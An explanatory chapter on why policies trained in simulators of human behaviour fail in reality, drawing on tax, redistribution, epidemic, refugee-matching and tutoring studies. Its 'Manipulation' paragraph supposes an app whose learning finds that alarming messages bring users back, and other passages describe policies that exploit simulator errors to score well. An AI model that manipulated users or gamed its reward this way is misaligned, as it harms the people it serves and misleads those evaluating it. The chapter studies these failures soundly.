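- *γ* is the minimum curvature of the error around its lowest point, and has nothing to do with discounting.

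Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most *εβ*/*γ*, so retraining converges if *ε* is smaller than *γ*/*β*. With a factor of one half, ten rounds reduce the distance about a thousandfold. If people respond more strongly, retraining can fail. Suppose a traffic app forecasts whether a road will be jammed, and drivers all avoid the road when the app forecasts a jam and all take it otherwise. Each forecast is then wrong, and retraining on the result flips it to the opposite forecast, which is also wrong.

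The brushing app behaves the same way. After the team moves to 14 prompts, it measures an effect of −0.04 per prompt, and the updated simulator recommends as few as possible. If the team keeps one weekly prompt to have something to measure, that prompt adds 0.09 and the simulator recommends 14 again. The policy alternates between 14 and 1 and never reaches 5. A more cautious team might add one weekly prompt at a time for as long as the measured effect per prompt is positive. That team stops at 10, where the prompts have no effect, but the simulator matches the data and retraining changes nothing.

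*Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) explains that the theory assumes outcomes change smoothly with the model and doesn't need to specify what people want. It therefore covers strategic borrowers as a special case. Its main limitation here is that the function *D* must stay fixed over time, so that deploying the same model in March and in June produces the same outcomes. Habituation and disengagement violate this assumption, because people respond differently in the tenth week of a policy than in the first. Each round of retraining is also a deployment, so people live with each unsuccessful model until the next one replaces it.

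### A tax policy tested on players

One answer to Lucas is to let simulated people relearn their behaviour whenever the rule changes. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020) does this for income tax. Four simulated workers with different skills gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses for money, but gathering and building take effort. A planner sets the tax rates for seven income brackets at the start of each of ten tax periods, and the revenue goes back to the workers in equal shares. Reinforcement learning trains the workers to maximise their own benefit and, at the same time, trains the planner to maximise equality multiplied by total income.

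This kind of training is unstable because each side keeps changing the problem the other has to solve. Zheng and colleagues first trained the workers without taxes, then introduced taxes and gradually raised the maximum rate from 10% to 100%. The resulting tax policy scored 16% higher than the next best, which came from a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. Compared with no taxes, it raised equality by 47% and reduced total income by 11%.

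The simulated workers also learned to avoid tax. The most skilled alternated between high and low incomes from one period to the next, which lowered their average tax rate. Nobody had programmed this behaviour, so simulated people who learn can reveal strategic responses that fixed equations would miss.

Zheng and colleagues then recruited US participants on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to play as the workers for real money. Groups of four played under no taxes, US federal rates, the Saez rates and a schedule from the AI Economist. In the first batch, 58 people played 51 usable rounds. The AI schedule did about as well as the Saez rates on equality multiplied by income, and significantly better than no taxes. In the second batch, which had 60 usable rounds, the AI schedule did significantly better than all three alternatives on a different measure that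 gives more weight to the poorest players.

The trial didn't test the policy that had the 16% advantage in simulation, so these results don't show that the advantage vanished with real people. That policy changed its rates from period to period, but the players faced a single fixed schedule, which had performed about as well as the Saez rates in simulation too. Zheng and colleagues chose this schedule from the candidates that did at least as well as the alternatives, after finding that policies with more randomness transferred poorly.

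The human players also played a different game from the simulated workers. They could not trade, because the team found no trading screen that people could use well enough, and gathering no longer required effort. People earned less than the simulated workers, so the team divided the income thresholds by three. It also dropped 14 of the 125 rounds because total income was too low, which it attributed to players losing their connections or not taking part. That may be right, but taxes also affect income, so income is a risky basis for deciding which rounds to exclude.

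The most informative difference was that players used their houses to wall off areas containing resources and to trap one another in corners. The simulated workers could have done the same but had learned not to, perhaps because they gained more from trade. Zheng and colleagues think the lack of trade partly explains the players' behaviour.

A follow-up paper, *The AI Economist* (2021), reports that the method finds the theoretically optimal taxes in simple one-step economies. This is a good check on the algorithm, but both the theory and the simulation assume that workers maximise their own benefit. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the ranking of tax policies holds only if people have no responses beyond the actions in the model. A simulated worker can't move abroad, hide income or vote the planner out. A further problem is that the simulated workers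 did not use blocking, even though the model allowed it.

### Redistribution games with models of real players

*Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) compares self-interested simulated players with simulated players that imitate real ones. In each round of the game, four players receive coins, one of them usually more than the others, and decide how many to pay into a shared fund. The fund grows by 60% and is then divided among the players by a rule called a *mechanism*. The players play ten rounds under each of two mechanisms, then vote for the one they want to play under again.

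The team collected around 4,000 records of people playing, some of them incomplete, and trained neural networks to imitate how those people played and voted. They then used reinforcement learning to search for the mechanism that would win the most votes from these imitation players. They tested the result on new people, added the new data to the imitation players' training data, and repeated the process. The final mechanism pays people according to the share of their own coins that they contribute, but returns almost nothing to anyone who contributes less than about half.

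Another 2,508 people then compared this mechanism with three standard ones. It won 66.2% of the votes against equal shares and 60.8% against a rule that returns each person's own contribution plus its growth. It won 54.5% against the third, which pays people in proportion to the share of their starting coins that they contribute. Where starting coins were most unequal, it got 47.4% against this rival, too close to 50% to show which mechanism people preferred. The third mechanism had also been the strongest rival in earlier tests with the imitation players.

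For comparison, the team trained a second mechanism in the same way, but with simulated players who maximised their own earnings. Among 736 new people, 57.2% preferred the mechanism trained on imitations of humans. The second mechanism had learned to neglect the richest player and pay the three poorer ones, who were the majority of voters. Real rich players responded by no longer contributing, which left everyone worse off. The two mechanisms did equally well when all four players started with the same amount, so the self-interested players were an adequate substitute for people only in that case.

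A later game gives the best evidence that a simulator can predict how people respond to a new rule. In *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024), a manager hands out money from a common pool to four players in each of 40 rounds. Each player chooses how much to return, and that amount grows by 40%. The pool can never hold more than its starting amount of 200, and the game ends if it empties.

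Simple rules for dividing the money did badly. When the manager gave everyone an equal share, players kept the money and the pool usually collapsed. When the manager paid players in proportion to what they had last returned, anyone who returned nothing got nothing from then on. In 60% of those games, at least one player was still active at the end, but never all four.

The team again trained imitation players on human records, then trained a policy to act as manager. The policy learned to cut off players who returned nothing for between one and five rounds and then tempt them back with a generous offer. It also shared more equally when the pool was full. In a trial with 640 new people, groups under this policy took home about 150% more than under the best simple rule, with much less inequality. The results for real and imitation players overlapped closely.

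Koster and colleagues then wrote a simple rule to capture what the learned policy seemed to be doing. The rule allocates resources in proportion to contributions until the pool is nearly full, then shares them equally. Simulations with the imitation players, which had not been trained on data from this rule, predicted that it would do about as well as the learned policy. The next trial with people confirmed this.

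A second policy, learned by retraining on the new data, produced slightly higher total earnings than the simple rule but more inequality. The players clearly preferred the simple rule, which they found fairer and easier to understand. The team had explained it to them in advance, much as Lucas recommended.

Behaviour also changed with experience. In a final trial, 80 groups played three games in a row. Earnings rose from the first game to the third under the learned policy and fell under the proportional rule, so a comparison after one game would have understated the difference. In simulations with the imitation players, games under the first learned policy were predicted to last up to 271 rounds on average, but games of about 40 rounds are too short to test this.

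These games have several advantages for simulation that a tax authority, a school or a clinic mostly lacks. The records for the common-pool game came from a range of randomly chosen sharing rules, which gave the simulator good coverage. The game recorded every choice and everything the players could see about the pool and one another's payments. Test participants came from the same kind of online platform as those in the training data, and sessions took about half an hour, so it was practical for the team to collect new data and retrain. Players could not take their money elsewhere or talk to one another. When analysing the tests, the researchers excluded games in which someone dropped out, so the results do not show whether the simulators can predict disengagement.

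### A university reopens

Epidemics combine nearly all the difficulties. People's behaviour drives the spread, the spread changes their behaviour, and nobody can run the same outbreak twice. In a well-documented example from autumn 2020, the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign relied on a simulation of students and the virus to judge a plan before trying it. The simulation involved no learning algorithm, but it served the same purpose as a human-response simulator.

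*Mitigation of SARS-CoV-2 transmission at a large public university* (Ranoa, Holland and colleagues, 2022) describes a plan to test everyone twice a week and isolate those who were infected. It used a model that followed each simulated student through classes and social life. In the model, each infected person would infect almost three others without precautions. Masks, distancing and tests twice a week would reduce that figure to 0.35, and adding contact tracing and an exposure-notification app would reduce it to 0.19. An outbreak shrinks when the figure is below 1.

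News outlets reported different forecasts of total cases. KFF Health News, in *Students mass migration back to college gets a failing grade*, said the model showed that cases could stay below 500 for the whole semester. Michigan Public (2020) reported that the university's researchers had expected about 700, and that the campus passed 700 in just under two weeks of classes. Time reported more than 1,800 cases by 13 September. CU-CitizenAccess, a local news site, reported a higher forecast, with a peak of between 1,300 and 2,800 cases in the first few weeks, depending on the measures taken.

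The modellers had expected students to go to parties, but not that students who knew they were infected would attend or host them. Ahmed Elbanna, one of the lead modellers, told The Daily Illini that the baseline scenario assumed such students would isolate (*Professors highlight issues with University's COVID-19 predictions*, 2020). The epidemiologist Rebecca Smith told WOSU (2020) that the modellers had also not expected students to ignore calls from contact tracers, and that tracing was slower than they had assumed.

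A simplified calculation shows why isolation matters. Ranoa and colleagues estimated that testing everyone every three and a half days multiplies the number of people each case infects by 0.45, if people isolate as soon as they test positive. Suppose masks and distancing have brought that number to 2. Testing reduces it to 0.9, and the outbreak dies out. If two in ten of those who test positive carry on as before, the multiplier rises to 0.8 × 0.45 + 0.2 = 0.56, so each case infects 1.12 others and the outbreak grows.

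The modellers did consider disobedience. Nigel Goldenfeld, who led the work with Sergei Maslov, told CU-CitizenAccess that the model allowed for a fraction of people not complying, but that no model could have predicted the illegal parties. Ranoa and colleagues also report a run in which only 60% of students complied with testing, isolation and quarantine, and each case still infected only 0.5 others. The pattern of disobedience matters as well as the fraction. A few evenings with an infected student in a crowded room can start a large outbreak, but a simulator that spreads disobedience evenly across students will rarely produce such evenings.

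The university warned that there could be 8,000 cases by the end of term if the early rate continued, and it imposed new restrictions. IPM Newsroom reports in *What The University Of Illinois Learned From Reopening Amid The Pandemic* that the restrictions worked and daily cases fell to single digits for a time, though small gatherings later spread the virus again. Ranoa and colleagues count more than a million tests that autumn and no hospital admissions or deaths from COVID-19 in the university community. The model was right that frequent testing would help but wrong about how many students would fall ill. The university coped because it was counting real cases every day and could change the rules.

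### Do epidemic agents let the population react?

Researchers have also used reinforcement learning to choose lockdowns and travel restrictions. In *A Two-Stage Simulation Framework for Evaluating AI Policy Recommendations*, Abdollahi, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) trained a model to do this using COVID-19 records from 186 countries. Each week, the model chooses one of three levels of lockdown and one of three levels of travel restriction. It chose moderate travel restrictions almost all the time, with a moderate lockdown in 57% of its decisions and no lockdown in 41%. On a measure that combines infections, deaths and recoveries, it scored about 12.5 after 100 simulated weeks, compared with 9.5 for the governments' actual choices.

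In a second study, Abdollahi and colleagues trained the policy in a simulator that moves people between five groups: susceptible, exposed, infected, recovered and dead. In their published equations, infected people pass on the virus at a constant rate, so nobody stays at home because deaths are rising or starts seeing friends again because the rules have gone on too long. They acknowledge that the simulator simplifies compliance, and they leave "adaptive social behaviors" to future work. They also warn that a policy trained on simulated data may learn quirks of the simulator.

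Some epidemic models do include people tiring of restrictions, such as one that Abdollahi and colleagues cite, which Hazhir Rahmandad and others fitted to 92 countries. Leaving out how people react can bias the choice of policy in two ways. A simulator that ignores frightened people staying at home without being told to will exaggerate what a lockdown adds. One that ignores a gradual decline in compliance will exaggerate what a long lockdown achieves. The second error favours mild restrictions that last for many months, because the simulated population follows them as closely in the last week as in the first.

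## How training in a simulator turns its errors into failures

Training searches for the policy with the highest simulated score. A policy can score highly because it works well or because the simulator's estimate is too high, and training selects for both equally. A few errors in the simulator can therefore determine which policy is chosen.

Suppose a brushing simulator predicts correctly on 99 of every 100 logged evenings. The hundredth follows a long burst of prompts, and the simulator wrongly predicts better brushing. A policy that sends bursts all the time would make this rare error occur every evening. In *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) attribute the problem to developers fitting simulators to be accurate on average, while a trained policy's real performance depends on the worst simulator errors it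 can reach.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a simulator as exploitable if policy A beats policy B in the simulator while B beats A in reality. The paper proves that such reversals are almost unavoidable once the candidates include every slight adjustment of some policy. The exceptions are simulators that rank all the policies in the same order as their real performance, and cases where every policy scores the same. The theorem does not establish how large the reversal is, so A might really produce only one second less brushing a year than B.

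### How small errors add up

The *simulation lemma* gives an upper limit on the errors. Assume that each reward lies between 0 and 1, and that the simulator gets the rewards right but puts a share of the probability, at most *e*, on the wrong next state. (This share is the *total variation distance*.) If a user will brush tonight with probability 0.60 and the simulator predicts 0.61, *e* is 0.01.

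Let *D* be the largest gap, over all starting states, between a policy's true value and its simulated value. The derivation takes three steps:

1. Rewards of at most 1 add up to at most 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ), so the value of any state lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ).
2. At the first step, the simulator misplaces a share *e* of the probability. This can change the value of the future by at most *e*/(1−γ), and the future counts with a factor of γ, so the first step contributes at most γ*e*/(1−γ).
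3. From the next state onwards the gap is again at most *D*, which discounting reduces to γ*D*.

Together these give *D* ≤ γ*e*/(1−γ) + γ*D*. Moving γ*D* to the left and dividing by 1−γ gives *D* ≤ γ*e*/(1−γ)².

With *e* at 0.01, the policy's value can be wrong by 0.9 out of a possible 10 when γ is 0.9, and by 99 out of a possible 100 when γ is 0.99. An error of one percentage point per step is minor over a horizon of ten decisions, but over a hundred the lemma guarantees almost nothing about the policy's value.

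This is a worst case, in which every error shifts the result in the same direction and by as much as possible. The formula also gives too high a figure, because it counts a new share *e* at every step, even after the simulated person has diverged from the real one. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, remove this double counting and reduce the two figures to 0.83 and 49.7.

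The lemma's bound cannot be made smaller, because a simulator that omits quitting can produce the largest error the bound allows. Suppose a user produces a reward of 1 at every decision until they delete the app, which happens with probability 0.01 after each decision. If the simulator leaves out deletion and γ is 0.99, the expected discounted total is 100 in the simulator, while the true value is about 50.

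A policy trained in an inaccurate simulator can perform worse than the best policy by up to twice the bound on the simulator's error in estimating a policy's value. This is because the simulator may underestimate the best policy and overestimate the one that training picks.

Errors stay smaller when the system plans only a short way ahead and often checks its current state. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports little difference between predicted and actual returns on one simulated control task, probably because the system predicted only a few steps ahead and replanned at every step. A contextual bandit such as Oralytics does not plan ahead at all, which stops errors in the dynamics from accumulating but also leaves delayed harm out of the calculation.

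The harder condition is that *e* must hold for every state and action, including those nobody has tried. A check against logged data measures only the average error in situations that the logs contain. The two reminder models from earlier both fitted their logs perfectly, but their predictions differed by 30 percentage points for evenings that the logs did not contain. At least one model was therefore wrong by 15 points or more.

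### Why the best-looking policy disappoints

Choosing the policy with the highest simulated score tends to overestimate its benefit, even when the simulator's estimate for each policy is unbiased. Suppose a team simulates ten policies, each of which would actually produce 100 seconds of brushing per session. The estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 3 seconds. The largest of ten such errors averages about 1.54 standard deviations, so the top-scoring policy appears to produce about 104.6 seconds on average. With 100 policies, the largest error averages about 2.51 standard deviations, and the top score rises to about 107.5 seconds.

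Statisticians call this the *winner's curse* or the *optimiser's curse*. If the errors lie in the simulator's equations, simulating more users does not shrink them. Errors from a single simulator are rarely independent, which reduces the effect, but reinforcement learning compares far more than 100 policies.

If all the candidates are equally good, the team's only mistake is to expect too much from the one it picks. But if some are better than others, it may also pick a worse one. A policy that really adds 3 seconds would usually score lower than the luckiest of 99 policies that add nothing.

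The effect can be much larger when a policy makes a separate choice for each person. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, simulated an agency that assigns refugees to 43 American locations, each with a fixed number of places. A refugee's chance of finding work was the average of one number for the person and one for the location. Swapping two refugees could change who was likely to find work but not how many, so no assignment could beat a random one. They then trained a model on 33,000 simulated placements and used it both to assign 1,000 new refugees and to predict the result. It predicted that employment would rise by around 60%. Published studies of refugee matching that used the same kind of evaluation had reported gains of 22% to 75%.

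Bastani and colleagues also surveyed papers in the journal *Management Science* that estimated a model from data and used it to improve decisions. Of 55 such papers, 53 relied on a model to evaluate the new policy, and 35 of these used the same model they had used to choose it. Sixteen of the 53 were about healthcare.

Using a second model, fitted to separate data, for the evaluation removes errors due to chance, but not errors that both models share. In a version of Bastani and colleagues' example, an outcome rises steadily with the dose of a treatment, reaches 100 at 99% of the maximum dose, and then plunges to 0 at the maximum. A straight line fitted to unlimited data from random doses has a typical error of about 6. It recommends the maximum dose, where it predicts an outcome of 99.5 but the real outcome is 0. A second line fitted to separate data makes the same prediction.

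Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that none of this proves that real refugee matching fails. In *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*, Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026) re-examined the original American estimates with methods that draw on real outcomes, giving weight to refugees whom the agency happened to send where the algorithm would have. The model had predicted a gain of 13 percentage points in employment, and three alternative estimates were between 10 and 14. That is reassuring, although the margins of error were wide and two of the three ranges included zero.

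*AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2026) reports a field trial in which the Swiss migration authority randomised about 2,000 refugee cases between 2020 and 2023. Placement officers received either the algorithm's choice of canton or one drawn in roughly the usual way, without knowing which. An earlier test on historical records had predicted that matching would raise third-year employment by 11 percentage points, but the rise in the trial was 4.6 points. Much of the shortfall may come from rules the earlier test left out, such as balancing nationalities across cantons.

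The predictions for the policy that the authority actually used are a fairer comparison. For refugees placed in 2022 and 2023, the model predicted a gain of 3.0 percentage points in the share of months employed, and the trial measured 3.9. For those placed in 2020 and 2021, the model also predicted a gain, but the measured effects were indistinguishable from zero. The model had learned mostly from the labour market before the pandemic, so this error came from a change in the labour market rather than from selection.

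### A tutor for pupils who never forget

A simulator can also be misleading because of what it leaves out. *PedagoReLearn* (Hallmark, 2026) trained a tutoring policy on simulated learners who advance through four levels of mastery for each concept and never slip back. At each step the policy chooses to teach, quiz or review. Every step subtracts 1 point, a correct quiz answer adds 1, a wrong one subtracts 0.2, and mastering every concept adds 500.

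The trained policies reached mastery in about 25 or 26 steps, depending on how much detail they could observe. A fixed rotation of the three actions took 37.33 steps. Random choice also took 37.33 steps, with no variation between runs, which is odd for a random policy and makes the size of the improvement doubtful.

Quizzes made up 36% to 39% of the trained policies' actions, compared with a third in the rotation, and reviews fell to about 30%. The tilt is mild, and the lack of forgetting is only part of the explanation. A correct quiz answer cancels the cost of the step, while teaching and reviewing earn nothing immediately, so the reward favours quizzes too. But these learners have no use for review as protection against forgetting. A real pupil might reach "mastery" in 25 steps and lose half of it by the summer, and the simulator would still count a complete success. Hallmark involved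 no real learners, so whether the policy would help or hurt them is unknown. (A later section covers fractions tutors that researchers tried on both simulated and real students.)

### What the usual remedies leave untouched

Engineers who train robots in simulators have developed several defences against these errors. The table below shows how each would work in the earlier example of weekly prompts. There, each prompt added 0.08 brushing sessions in the simulator, but its true effect was 0.10 − 0.01*n* extra sessions at *n* prompts a week. The table assumes that the logs contain weeks with one to three prompts. In two of the rows, the penalty is a constant times (*n* − 2)², and the forecasts exclude it.

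| Training method | Prompts chosen | Forecast (sessions a week) | True result (sessions a week) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 14 | +1.12 | −0.56 |
| Vary the effect per prompt from 0.04 to 0.12 | 14 | +1.12 | −0.56 |
| Prepare for the worst case in that range | 14 | +0.56 | −0.56 |
| Penalise unfamiliar numbers, constant 0.004 | 12 | +0.96 | −0.24 |
| Penalise unfamiliar numbers, constant 0.01 | 6 | +0.48 | +0.24 |
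| Allow only one to three prompts | 3 | +0.24 | +0.21 |

*Domain randomisation* trains one policy across many versions of the simulator, each with different parameter values. This helps when a parameter is uncertain and the range of values includes the true one. It fails here because the simulator's equation is wrong. In every version, each prompt helps as much as the last, so the best policy is always to send 14 prompts.

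Worst-case training chooses the policy that does best in the least favourable version of the simulator. With effects between 0.04 and 0.12, it still chooses 14 prompts. If the team widened the range to include negative effects, the chosen policy would send no prompts and lose the 0.25 sessions that five prompts would add. As Dann and colleagues point out, such methods often need a known range of errors, which developers don't have when they learn the simulator from data.

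Other methods lower the score of actions that the data cover poorly. *Beyond Conservatism* (2026) describes two such methods. MOReL discourages a policy from entering uncertain regions, and MOPO subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from the reward. In the table, one penalty produces nearly the best possible result and a weaker one does harm, but there is little in the logs to show which to choose. Uncertainty is commonly measured by fitting several simulators and checking where their predictions differ. If all the simulators assume that every prompt has the same effect, their predictions for 14 prompts can be close to each other but wrong.

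Staying close to past practice has worked well in robotics. In *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience*, Yu, Huey and colleagues (2026) first trained a robot hand to imitate real demonstrations. They then improved it in a simulator, restricting it to actions the imitation policy could already produce, plus small corrections. Across eight real tasks, the average success rate rose from 37.8% to 89.9%, compared with 59.5% for the best alternative. In their example, an arm reaches for a light bulb past a barrier that is missing from the simulator. Unrestricted training sends the arm into the barrier, which the demonstrations already avoid.

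Unlike a barrier, a user can change in response to repeated prompts, and someone who tolerated the first may resent the tenth. Each prompt in a long series can be a familiar action even if nobody has ever received the whole series. If the system does not record recent prompts, a rule that allows only familiar actions will allow the whole series. The rule also excludes improvements that past practice never included, such as five prompts a week in the example.

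None of the four remedies can correct for a missing variable, because each uses only the variables in the simulator. The nurse described earlier calls patients who sound low but never records their mood. A system that copies the nurse's records can match past practice on everything recorded, including the number of calls and the patients' ages and diagnoses, and still miss the patients who sounded low.

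Updating the simulator after deployment may not reveal the problem either, for the same reason that more logs under the old rule could not distinguish the two reminder models. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shop that keeps its usual order, sells out, and so never learns whether customers would have bought more. The shop could find out by ordering more, at a cost. In the paper's simulation of vending machines, randomised experiments usually did best when mistakes were expensive and demand had shifted at many machines. When demand had shifted at only a few, updating from ordinary sales did best. Experiments bring no gain if nothing has changed since the team built the simulator.

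Dann and colleagues propose deliberately searching for the simulator's errors. One algorithm searches for the policy whose simulated value is furthest from its real value, and another corrects the simulator using real data from the situations where it fails. On simulated control tasks, this reduced prediction errors in the important regions by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. When the simulator models people, the real data has to come from people. For the brushing app, the method would require a short trial of 14 prompts a week, but a hospital could hardly test a dangerous dose this way.

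### Failures that a test in the training simulator misses

A large simulation-to-reality gap is a sign that something is wrong, but a policy with no gap can still cause harm that the reward does not measure.

The mildest failure is a policy that brings no benefit, like the refugee assignments in Bastani and colleagues' simulation. Testing the policy in the simulator it was trained in repeats the calculation that made it look good, and a larger test only makes the inflated figure more precise. Bastani and colleagues also evaluated their assignments with models retrained on resampled data. The false gain was as large as before with one type of model, and smaller but still large with another. With a third type it mostly disappeared, though not in other versions of the experiment.

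*Harm hidden in an average* is harder to notice because the headline result can be correct. If a policy adds half a session a week for 90% of users and removes three a week for the other 10%, the average rises by 0.15 sessions. When simulated people are too alike, as they were even in the best HeartSteps simulator, they all show roughly the average response, so nobody in the test gets worse. Field trials have a milder version of this problem. The Swiss trial compared the outcomes of two groups, and Bansak and colleagues note that such a comparison cannot identify which individuals gained or lost.

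*Disengagement* cannot occur in a simulator if the simulated people are unable to leave, as with Hallmark's learners and the simulated users in the early Oralytics tests. Pressuring people into a little more effort then has no later downside in the simulator, so training can favour policies that would drive real people away.

*Manipulation* means raising the reward by changing the person in ways that do not serve them. Suppose a health app earns a reward each time a user checks in, and alarming messages bring worried users back. If the simulator includes this reaction, training can find the tactic and the test will record it as a success. If it does not, the test cannot show the tactic, but a system that keeps learning after deployment may discover it with real users. (A later section describes experiments on manipulation with language models.)

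A more accurate simulator does not solve this last problem. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that for any exploitable simulator, there is a faulty reward that reverses the ranking of the same two policies in an accurate simulator. The converse is false, because some faulty rewards mislead even when the simulator is perfect. To detect manipulation, a tester has to measure something other than the reward, such as how anxious the app's users have become.

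## Tutoring policies tested first on simulated and then on real students

Hallmark tested a tutoring policy only on simulated learners. Shayan Doroudi, Vincent Aleven and Emma Brunskill twice used simulated pupils to assess new policies for a fractions tutor and then tried the policies in schools. Both times, the simulations predicted better test scores, but the trial found no significant difference.

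### A fractions tutor and a single student model

The tutor is a website that teaches fourth and fifth graders (about nine to eleven years old) to name, compare and add fractions. Some of its problems explain an idea, some let pupils work out a rule through practice, and some build speed. Research on learning had not firmly established the best order for these problems, so the team hoped to find it from data. The policy had to choose each pupil's next problem from a set of 155.

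The first two problems alone can come in 155 × 154 = 23,870 orders, but the team's first set of records covered only a little over 1,000 pupils. These pupils took a test, used the tutor for several sessions and then retook the test. A completely random order would have given the best coverage but poor teaching. As a compromise, the tutor presented the first 26 problems in a sensible progression with some random choice within it, and the rest at random.

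The team then fitted a *student model*, a simulator of a pupil's responses, and used it to develop and assess adaptive policies. More than 300 pupils took part in the first experiment, each under one of five policies. The baseline policy did not adapt to the pupil. It went through the three topics in order twice and set only practice problems, chosen at random within each topic. None of the other policies led to significantly better test scores than the baseline. The team had relied on one student model to predict the results, and it had overestimated how well the adaptive policy would work.

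Part of the trouble was that the simulation gave every pupil 40 problems, whatever the policy. In the classroom, pupils under the baseline completed about 48 on average, because practice problems tended to be the quickest type, while pupils under the other policies averaged 28 or fewer. The simulation therefore overestimated the number of problems completed by at least 43% under the other policies and underestimated it by about a sixth under the baseline.

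### Testing a policy on several kinds of simulated pupil

*Robust Evaluation Matrix* (2017) describes the method the team developed in response. A policy derived from a student model usually looks good when the same model simulates the pupils, for the same reasons that the winner's curse occurs. The team therefore fits several student models with different assumptions about learning, simulates every candidate policy with each model, and puts the results in a table with one row per model.

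The scores below, out of 16, are invented. Policy A comes from a model in which pupils never forget, so it assigns no review, while Policy B assigns some.

| Student model | Baseline | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils never forget | 8.0 | 11.0 | 9.0 |
| Pupils forget skills they stop practising | 8.0 | 7.0 | 8.5 |
| Pupils learn less as they tire | 8.0 | 7.5 | 8.5 |

Policy B is the better candidate for a trial because it beats the baseline in every row, although its predicted gain is smaller than policy A's. A developer who saw only the top row would choose policy A for its predicted gain of three points, but the other rows show that this gain depends on pupils never forgetting.

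*Robust Evaluation Matrix* applies the method to the fractions tutor and to a concept-learning task from earlier research. There, the method could identify a policy likely to work poorly for real students and one likely to help them. But the team developed it after the first fractions experiment had failed, so its success there is partly hindsight, and choosing a policy for a new trial was a harder test.

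### The second fractions experiment

The first experiment suggested that pupils might benefit from completing more problems, so the team tried a simple policy that ordered problems by how long earlier pupils had spent on them, starting with the quickest. The student models gave conflicting predictions about whether this policy would beat the baseline.

The team then had the tutor skip problems on skills a pupil had probably mastered. The tutor used Bayesian knowledge tracing to estimate the probability that the pupil had mastered each skill, and skipped a problem if the estimate was at least 0.9 for every skill it involved. The forecasts improved considerably with this rule. The models predicted gains over the baseline of between 0.31 and 2.23 points out of 16, and most predicted at least one point. To make the forecasts more robust, the team had fitted the same models separately to two sets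 of records, which came from different years, pupils and policies.

In the trial of 220 pupils, those under the new policy scored 7.97 on the final test and those under the baseline scored 8.12. The pupils under the new policy had started slightly lower and improved more, by 1.55 points against 1.32. That difference of 0.23 was not statistically significant and was smaller than any of the models had predicted.

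A trial of this size cannot detect a small benefit. If pupils' final scores had a standard deviation of about four points, the margin of error on the difference between two groups of 110 would be about one point either way. The result would be evidence against the higher forecasts but not the lowest. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) describes this as a common problem with classroom trials of tutoring policies, because groups are small, pupils start with very different knowledge, and the policies usually differ little in their effects even when everyone learns a lot.

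### Why the student models were wrong together

When the team looked for the cause, it found a mistake about time that all the student models shared:

1. In the earlier records, pupils had typically reached the "quick" problems after completing many others, which may be why they were quick.
2. Each student model drew the time for a problem from those records, without considering when in the course the pupil would meet it.
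3. The new policy moved these problems to the start.
4. Pupils who met them at the start took much longer over them than earlier pupils had.

Suppose a problem takes four minutes at the start of the course and two minutes late in the course. In a simulation that uses the late time throughout, a new pupil completes 30 problems in the first hour, but a real pupil completes 15. The policy's predicted advantage came largely from fitting in more practice, so an error of this kind removes much of that advantage.

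The recorded times depended on the policy that had set the order of the problems, as well as on the problems themselves. The economic models that Lucas criticised also treated numbers as fixed when they depended on policy. The matrix did not reveal this mistake because every row contained it. Adding more student models would have helped only if at least one had accounted for a pupil's experience when predicting time.

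The pupils in the second experiment also differed considerably from those in the earlier records. The team had tried to prepare for this by fitting models to different groups of earlier pupils, and the new policy had still come out ahead. In a more extensive analysis after the trial, the predicted advantage was much smaller for pupils from one school district. The team thinks the change in the order of problems may have mattered more than the change in pupils, but the trial cannot separate the two effects.

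A better simulator could predict how long a pupil will take from the pupil's earlier work. Alternatively, the policy could track how long the pupil actually takes and adjust. The second option relies less on the prediction, because the policy can respond to a slow start by changing the next problem, before the final test.

### Student models that fit well and disagree

The fractions experiment shows that student models can agree and still be wrong. In *RankCert*, Kadir (2026) studied how often they agree, using five types of student model fitted to records from 5,000 users of a learning platform. One was based on Bayesian knowledge tracing, another counted past practice, and the others used more elaborate descriptions of a pupil's history. All five passed a test of how well they predicted real answers.

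Kadir then used the five types of model to rank eight tutoring policies in a simulated benchmark. Depending on the subject area, two models picked the same best policy between 27% and 46% of the time, compared with 12.5% if they had picked at random. These figures do not measure how often models would disagree about an actual tutor, because Kadir designed three of the four kinds of scenario to be ambiguous, contradictory or badly described by the models.

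Simulating 300 pupils instead of 30 reduced the random variation within each model, but the models still disagreed with each other. A model's accuracy at predicting answers was only weakly correlated (0.14) with how well its ranking of policies matched the others. A developer who picks the student model that predicts answers best may therefore gain little confidence in the policy it recommends.

As a remedy, Kadir proposes recommending a policy only if it passes a series of checks, such as remaining the best when any one model is left out. Otherwise the procedure returns a result of "not enough evidence to choose". It recommended a policy in 48 of 1,280 settings, all of which had at least 120 simulated pupils and came from the scenarios designed to be stable. In 20 of the 48, another policy was in fact slightly better.

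Whether such caution is worthwhile depends on the penalty for not choosing a policy. With the penalty Kadir had fixed in advance, the procedure did better overall than always trusting one model, but with twice that penalty it did worse. When it recommended a policy, its choices were no better on average than those of a simpler rule that used one model and abstained when unsure. No pupils took part, so a policy that passes all the checks would still need a trial with pupils.

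### The record up to 2019

The two null results led Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill to ask how other teams had fared. Their 2019 review covers research back to the 1960s. They found 41 studies that compared a learned teaching policy with another policy on real students. At least 42 more papers developed policies from records or simulations without testing them on anyone.

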